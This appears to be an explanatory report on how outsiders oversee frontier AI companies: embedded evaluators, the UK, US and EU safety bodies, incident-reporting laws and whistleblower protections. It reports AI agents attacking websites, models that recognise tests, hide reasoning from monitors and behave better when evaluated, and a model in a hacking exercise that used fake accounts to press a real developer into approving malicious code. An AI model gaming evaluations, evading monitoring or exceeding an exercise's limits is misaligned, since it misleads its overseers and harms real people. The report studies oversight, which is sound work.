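As of early December 2026, no other frontier developer appears to have given outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI has come closest, with the August investigation and the three-week test of its monitoring system. Both were temporary and limited to a defined subject, so the evaluators were not there to notice other problems.

Google and Meta took part in the four-company pilot, and METR lists Amazon among the companies it has tried out risk assessments with. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors, but an auditor who checks a company's controls isn't necessarily allowed to work on site or look around.

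*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. A legal requirement would remove the disadvantage Anthropic now has from revealing more than its competitors do. It would also stop a company from ending the arrangement when the evaluators found something embarrassing.

### What an evaluator at the next desk still misses

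Employee-level access does not reveal what employees don't know. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have understood the significance of the agents' strange activity in May, or might have missed it as the company's leaders did. Six people cannot follow everything in a company that has recruited thousands, and most employees do not attend the meetings where senior executives decide whether to release a model.

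An evaluator that works at several companies also has to keep each company's secrets from the others. METR's confidentiality policy tells its staff not to comment on AI developers on the basis of non-public information, except in official communications. METR also lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model see its outputs, and gives such models animal code names so that other colleagues do not know which company made them. Rivals could not trust the same evaluator without these precautions, but someone who learned that one developer was much more careless than another could not simply warn the careless developer's competitors.

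Deep access makes evaluators targets as well. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information. As evaluators see more of companies' secrets, a successful attack on one evaluator could expose several developers at once.

Even a well-informed evaluator needs something definite to check. Cotra argues that AI companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of their models are far too vague to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies report results from tests of whether their models behave as intended, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. She would rather outside investigators form their own hypotheses about the risks and look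 for evidence, as scientists do, than start from the claims a company chooses to make. She also thinks they should publish as much of that evidence as they can.

An evaluator could check a claim that a company's monitoring system covers every internal agent and catches nine out of ten staged attacks, but could not check in the same way a claim that its safeguards are "robust", because people may disagree about what that word requires. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research was unusually precise, so METR could compare it with the company's private figures and object to the wording.

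## What can governments and their safety institutes see?

METR works inside Anthropic with the company's permission, which Anthropic could withdraw. A government can make such access a legal duty. The European Union has done so for developers that offer models there. Britain and the United States, whose safety institutes have tested frontier models since 2024 or earlier, still depend on agreements with the companies.

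| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | A government department | The Commerce Department's standards agency | The European Commission |
| How it gets access to a model | By agreement | By agreement | By discussion first, then by order |
| What it can do if a company refuses | Tell ministers or the public | Tell other parts of the government | Fine the company or restrict the model |
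| Whom it answers to | Ministers, who answer to Parliament | The commerce secretary, who answers to the president | The Commission, under the European Parliament and the EU courts |

### Britain's institute tests by invitation

AISI began work in 2023. It has no legal right to see models, but developers have usually let it test new ones before release, and it sometimes gets access to models that the public cannot buy. In the spring of 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model performed significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

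The institute also publishes broader surveys. According to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the first drew on two years of tests in areas such as cyber security, biology, autonomous behaviour and safeguards. AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. But AISI does not always say whose model it has tested. The newest model in its December 2026 findings appeared only under the code name DERWENT, and 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) notes that the institute did not name the company behind it.

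If a company ignores a finding, AISI can warn ministers or publish the result. It cannot delay the release or order a repair.

AISI's access also depends on a foreign government. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

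The exclusion either ended or was only partial, because Britain's AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November. But for some weeks in the autumn, customers could use models that AISI had apparently not been allowed to examine first.

### The American centre and the White House

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It also said that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI plan.

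The agreements provide for tests before a model's public release. No company has to sign one, and CAISI cannot stop a release if the results are bad. At the time of the May announcement, the administration was considering a stricter system in which the government would clear new models in advance, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

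The White House has ways to press a company even without such a system. It buys AI products, controls the export of advanced chips and can withhold help that a firm needs. If Politico's account is right, a request from the Office of the National Cyber Director was enough to make two of the leading developers change whom they showed their models to. Informal requests can work quickly, but no court or legislature reviews them, and the next one might have nothing to do with safety.

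### What the House of Commons committee wants

The limits of voluntary access are a main theme of *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. The committee called AISI's work invaluable but pointed out that AISI "is not a regulator". Cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen when the company and AISI disagree about whether a model is safe.

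The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and made recommendations on each:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable.
2. The government has no statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and internal deployment are too weak.
5. Companies need not provide evidence of safety before release.
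6. They need not report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
9. People who suffer harm lack adequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack adequate protection.

The second and seventh gaps matter most for AISI. A right of access would let it demand to see models that it currently has to ask for. If it were backed by a power to halt deployment, a company could no longer ignore an unwelcome finding until attention faded. The committee also wanted a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and said that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government "accountable to Parliament".

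The first gap may be the hardest to close. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Without an agreed threshold, an official with the power to stop a release would have to decide case by case, and a company would have good grounds to complain.

British law would also have limited reach. As the committee acknowledged, most of the advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might prefer to release it there later, or not at all. Parliament would have even less power over a model that a company uses only internally in California.

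The government does not appear to have published a formal reply by early December. In September, before the report, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, went somewhat further when he gave evidence to MPs on 30 November, calling the day "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne wrote that Burnham had taken up many of the report's principles, though Byrne had an obvious interest in saying so.

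Burnham read MPs part of a letter he had received from AISI the day before. The institute had told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that it was highly uncertain how far this would go. AISI has no power over developers, but it got a prime minister to read its warning aloud in Parliament, which few other monitors could do.

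### Brussels can compel, but prefers to talk

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office powers over companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The Next Web reported that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply wherever a company is headquartered.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that Article 91 allows the office to demand information from companies. A company that doesn't answer, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined under Article 101. If the information is not enough, or if a panel of scientists formally warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

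The largest fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. That might not deter a developer that expected to gain more from a few months' lead over its rivals. In serious cases, the office can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's website. Losing the European market would probably worry such a developer more than a fine.

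As of early December, the AI Office does not appear to have fined a developer or publicly ordered one to open a model for evaluation. It has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if needed. Companies may be more forthcoming in such talks than in response to a legal demand. Four months is also a short time to build a case, and models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But outsiders cannot tell whether the talks are productive or the office is reluctant to use its powers.

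The European Commission has been quicker to act where the harm was visible. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The investigation relied on the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, and on evidence that any user of X could see. A dangerous model kept inside a company produces no such public evidence. It may also fall outside the AI Act, whose duties apply mainly to models that a company has placed on the EU market.

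### Duties to report incidents

A duty to report incidents makes the company tell officials what they would not have known to ask about. Three such laws cover frontier developers:

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Responsible AI Safety and Education Act |
| Start | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
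| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

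What officials learn depends heavily on what counts as an incident. California's law lists four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if it shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. Deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count.

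Nobody is reported to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind in California's definition could cover that attack. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, whether the test they were taking was meant to provoke such behaviour, and how much the attack had raised the risk of catastrophe. The European code is clearer. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to make a first report. But the model that did most of the damage was unreleased, so it was not on sale in Europe.

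The deadlines also start only once the company knows, or has reason to believe, that something has happened. A 15-day limit would not have helped in May, when OpenAI's staff saw some of the agents' activity but didn't understand it. It may also slightly discourage a company from investigating too closely.

California does have one regular source of information about internal deployment. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess the risk of catastrophe from their own use of their models. The companies write these summaries themselves but can be fined for false ones, so officials have more reason to trust the summaries than a blog post.

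The public will learn much less than officials do. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and its annual summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated. A rival developer might learn from them that a certain kind of failure had happened, which is useful, but not which company it happened at.

Britain has no equivalent duty for AI developers. After the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether reporting requirements were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

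### Models that suspect a test

A right of access is less useful if the model behaves differently when somebody is checking it. In December 2026, AISI published findings from its pre-release tests of models. 凤凰网 reported that in 96 per cent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI had found in its own tests that agents wrote down much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper accompanying AISI's findings, concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

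Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 5 per cent of its tasks if it thought they were real. If it behaved the same way in tests, 100 runs would have a 99.4 per cent chance of exposing it. But if it suspected a test in 96 per cent of runs and behaved perfectly in those, it would misbehave in only 0.2 per cent of test runs, and the chance of exposing it in 100 runs would fall to about 18 per cent. The evaluator would need around 2,300 runs for a 99 per cent chance. If the model always suspected a test, no number of runs would expose it.

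This is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. The evidence on how much suspicion changes behaviour is mixed.

Some worrying evidence suggests that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of one task, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 per cent against 53). The experiment took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. Using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts,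 and 36 per cent of Opus 5.5's, that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not estimate how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated changed little, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. These results suggest that a model's guess about what the examiner wants matters more than whether it suspects it is being tested.

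AISI has found that a model that believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. In July 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's cyber safeguards. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one run in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

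Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in a simulated setting and found that its reasons for believing this were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommended that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model wrote that nothing was real.

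That advice is sensible for bad results, but it doesn't help with interpreting good ones. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better in the same exercise because training had improved them or because they had become better at noticing a test. Both explanations predict the same good result, so the result alone can't show which is correct.

Rivals, auditors and governments all face this difficulty because they all test the model in invented situations. It also arises with Chinese models, which went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, or compare the results with records of what the model does when people use it. OpenAI's researchers could make that comparison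 because OpenAI holds both sets of data. AISI would need the company's logs, which it does not get from customer access or a few weeks with an unreleased model.

### What only a government can see

Governments know things about threats that no company does. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has described hostile groups' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack planning and biological weapons. A developer can find out that its model explains how to culture a pathogen, but an intelligence agency may know that somebody is trying to culture one and which steps they are stuck on, and therefore which answers would be most dangerous. AISI and CAISI can use such knowledge to decide what to test without telling the company where it came from.

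Governments can also collect records about hardware. Chip exporters need licences for many sales abroad, and data centres need grid connections and building permits. A government could require electricity companies to report a data centre's hourly consumption, which would help to check whether the data centre is idle as agreed. Private researchers can get similar but less precise information from satellite images and public filings.

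Even hourly figures would reveal little about how a company was using its chips. The records also belong mostly to the governments of the countries where the data centres are. The US government could learn much about computing in Tennessee that the British government could not, and neither can inspect a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

Most governments see less inside AI companies than METR now does at Anthropic. Legal powers alone do not fix this, because an official has to know which document to ask for and be able to understand it. The Commons committee warned that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it has people with the right skills, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

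Despite its unusual expertise, even AISI was not watching its July exercise closely enough to stop it. It published an account on 4 August, paused its riskiest cyber tests, and restarted most of its testing around the start of October. By then, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designed them. A public body that tests dangerous models needs much the same containment as the companies it checks.

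### Security aims and company goodwill

Of all the monitors of AI developers, these three are the most clearly accountable to the public. When the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry in October, MPs questioned two former employees of AI companies, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Nobody can summon METR's staff in quite the same way. But these monitors are accountable only to their own country's voters. People in Britain, for example, bear some of the risk from American models but have no say over the US commerce secretary.

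It also runs through ministers who want other things from AI. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to set up "AI Growth Zones" as well as building the institute. Holding both roles let her take AISI's findings directly to the Prime Minister, but it also meant she was helping to attract AI investment while helping to test the investors' models. Leung is now AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce.

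The conflict is more obvious in the United States. The Commerce Department exists to promote American business, and it has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison in which models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek did worse than American ones. The criticisms may well have been fair, but an agency with that mission has a stronger motive to publicise a Chinese company's failings than an American one's. Readers also cannot see the results it has not published.

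A focus on national security also favours tests for help with cyberattacks and weapons, which spies and soldiers understand, over slower work such as checking whether a company keeps its promises. Security agencies may have reasons to keep a dangerous capability secret, or to want it for themselves. They may also withhold information from allies, as the White House apparently did with the September models, although a flaw that AISI found in one of them would have been just as useful to Americans.

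AISI depends on companies' goodwill, so it has the same reason as METR to go easy on them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. People moving between government and the companies add to the concern. Onwurah complained in the September letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI.

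AISI's handling of the July incident is evidence against the suspicion that it has become too lenient. It reported its own mistake, named Anthropic's model, and in October published an investigation that attributed the incident partly to the model's reasoning rather than entirely to an accident of the test. Anthropic published its own assessment the same day and kept giving AISI models to test. Nobody knows whether it would have kept doing so if AISI had recommended against a release.

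## What can whistleblowers see, and what protects them?

Outside testers such as AISI and METR can see only what a company agrees to show them, while its employees see its work from the inside. An employee may be in the room when a manager cuts a safety test short to meet a launch date, whereas an outside tester might see the result without learning that anyone had planned a longer test. Employees may also read a colleague's warning that nobody answered, and they use new models long before customers hear of them.

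Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. She reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could ever be safe to release, and that both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in internal tests. No customer could have discovered this, but readers could not question the sources and had to trust Mills to judge how much each one knew.

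Employees also miss much of what happens at their company. Someone who designs training tasks may never hear how the finished model did in safety tests, and a tester may not know what behaviour the training rewarded. Companies also restrict information on purpose. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff working on one secret model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. A company that fears leaks will divide its work further, so each disclosure may reduce what the next potential whistleblower knows.

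Even employees who know something may keep quiet. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the websites of several organisations besides Hugging Face, and that the company said nothing about at least one of these attacks for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Some of OpenAI's staff presumably knew, but none seems to have told the public before then.

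### The cases since 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that he had earlier upset managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied dismissing him for the warning. The public heard of the warning only because he described it in an interview that June.

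In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell how many former employees were bound by it. After the press coverage, OpenAI dropped the threat to the shares and released most former employees from the promise.

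Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter the next month, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding pay or shares.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
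3. Let current and former staff raise concerns about risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the letter's first request. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. No leading developer appears to have accepted the letter's fourth request.

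In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

Other employees have spoken out by resigning. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described safety researchers leaving OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other in February. In September, a researcher who had just left Anthropic said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). The statement was about people's beliefs and revealed no hidden test or decision, but it had an unusually large effect. Three senators from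 both parties began negotiating an AI safety bill largely because of the resignation, according to sources cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord on outside auditing, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. The company alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

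The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been a contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He said he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes.

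OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave few details, the researchers have an interest in defending their own version, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. But even if OpenAI was justified, colleagues who deal with evaluators may now tell them less than they are allowed to. The researchers feared that the company's account of the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Embedded evaluators could give worried employees someone nearby to talk to, but only if employees can do so without risking their jobs.

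### Whom the law protects

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and certain colleagues | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees |
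| EU rules | Anyone with a work connection, including contractors and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public in limited circumstances | Set by each country, including compensation |
| New York's general labour law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages |
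| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Workers, including many contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, or danger to anyone's health or safety | The employer or certain public bodies; others under stricter conditions | Compensation with no upper limit |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI company employees, and contractors in a later version | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |

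California has the most detailed law written for AI employees. Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The child-safety concerns at OpenAI would probably not have qualified as catastrophic.

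The law also protects far fewer people than its sponsors first intended. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, covered any employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrower coverage to late amendments. An engineer who works on speeding up training may notice that a colleague has skipped a safety test, but assessing that risk is not the engineer's job.

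That engineer still has some protection, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also preserves other employees' rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. If the company had promised the test in its framework, the engineer could report the omission as a breach of the law. The engineer's case would be much weaker if the company had never promised the test, or had quietly run a less rigorous one that fitted the wording.

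SB 53's rules of proof are generous to the employees it covers. A whistleblower must show that retaliation more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues and, according to FindLaw's copy of the law, must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

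Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and give them monthly updates on any investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except those that accuse them. A chief executive therefore cannot easily claim that a concern never left the safety team. But anonymity may not protect an employee who reports something from a meeting of five people, because the company could guess who reported it.

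SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or to METR. A safety researcher who took evidence of a catastrophic risk to METR would have to argue that doing so was only a step towards reporting it to an official, unless another law applied or the company had authorised the conversation. The Right to Warn letter had asked for a channel to this kind of independent organisation.

### Europe, New York, Congress and Britain

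The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can anonymously send documents in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. This is a much broader group than California's definition covers.

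In the first months of the EU's AI whistleblower channel, its users had no specific legal protection if their employer found out. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that this protection would start only in August 2026, when the EU's general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act. The directive lets people go straight to an authority and makes the employer prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. Whistleblowers can go public if an official report gets no proper response in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. A researcher in San Francisco could use the channel too, but would probably find it hard to enforce a European right against a Californian employer.

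New York's new AI law has no whistleblower protections (Davis Polk). The version lawmakers first considered would have protected contractors and subcontractors as well as employees, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The omission matters less than it might in most states, because New York's general labour law already covers reports of serious danger even when nobody has broken a law.

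Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar measure as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version appears to have become law by early December. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, praises the remedies and the wide range of officials whistleblowers can report to, but notes that the bill does not protect people who refuse to do something unlawful.

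Congress could also reduce existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another proposal that would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on the final wording, SB 53's whistleblower protections could lose force before any court had interpreted them.

Britain's general whistleblowing law already covers reports of danger to health or safety, though the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considers it insufficient for AI. The law protects people most readily when they report to their employer or to a public body on an official list. The AI Security Institute does not appear to be on that list, so an employee who went to it directly would have to meet stricter conditions to be protected.

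### Dangerous but legal

Under most whistleblower laws, protection depends on whether the employer has broken a rule, and few specific rules apply to AI. Suppose an employee at OpenAI had realised in June 2026 that the company's test environment could not contain its newest models. Running a model in a weak test environment may be reckless without being illegal. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected the employee for telling a government body. A warning is most useful before any harm occurs, but that is also when it is hardest to show that the company has broken the law.

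A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who wants to show an official that a legal training run is dangerous may have to describe the training method, which is probably a trade secret, and this immunity would not cover that disclosure.

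The federal bill would close much of this gap by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger. The US government has used that standard for its own employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. They contrast it with California's much higher threshold, but leave out SB 53's separate protection for reports that a developer has broken the state's AI law.

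The standard would still be open to dispute. A researcher who thinks a model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control may consider that an enormous danger, while a judge might find it too speculative. A company can leave less to dispute by making precise safety promises. California's law then lets employees report a broken promise, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

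### What companies promise their own staff

The Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The policy gives staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and preserves their right to go to government agencies. OpenAI published it only after the scandal over its exit agreements.

Anthropic made narrower promises in its 2024 safety policy. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, and complaints about that executive could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. This promise went further than a right to contact officials, though it protected criticism more clearly than publishing documents.

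xAI's 2025 risk framework mentioned protection for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That wording could exclude a risk that might take months to develop. Google and Meta have long had general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, but these codes were not written with dangerous AI models in mind.

OpenAI's dismissals show that the company can publish a policy against retaliation and still decide for itself that a conversation with an evaluator was a leak. A clearer policy would specify which evaluators employees may speak to and what they may share, and would let someone outside management hear disputes.

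### Does whistleblowing work?

The best evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Setting aside those that came to light through the company's own management, they found that no single kind of monitor dominated:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share |
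|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Industry regulators and similar bodies | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Short sellers, analysts and others accounted for the rest. Employees exposed more frauds than the auditors and the SEC, whose job was to look for such problems. But employees missed, or kept quiet about, most of these frauds, and the study could not count undiscovered ones.

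Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. In health care, employees can often sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Employees revealed 41 per cent of frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but a laboratory experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo also found that rewards made people more willing to report. The SEC now pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases.

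The same approach would need larger fines to work in AI. SB 53 provides no rewards, and even 30 per cent of its maximum fine for a violation would be $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo stood to lose. If rewards were tied to fines, a whistleblower who warned about something legal would also receive nothing, because there would be no fine.

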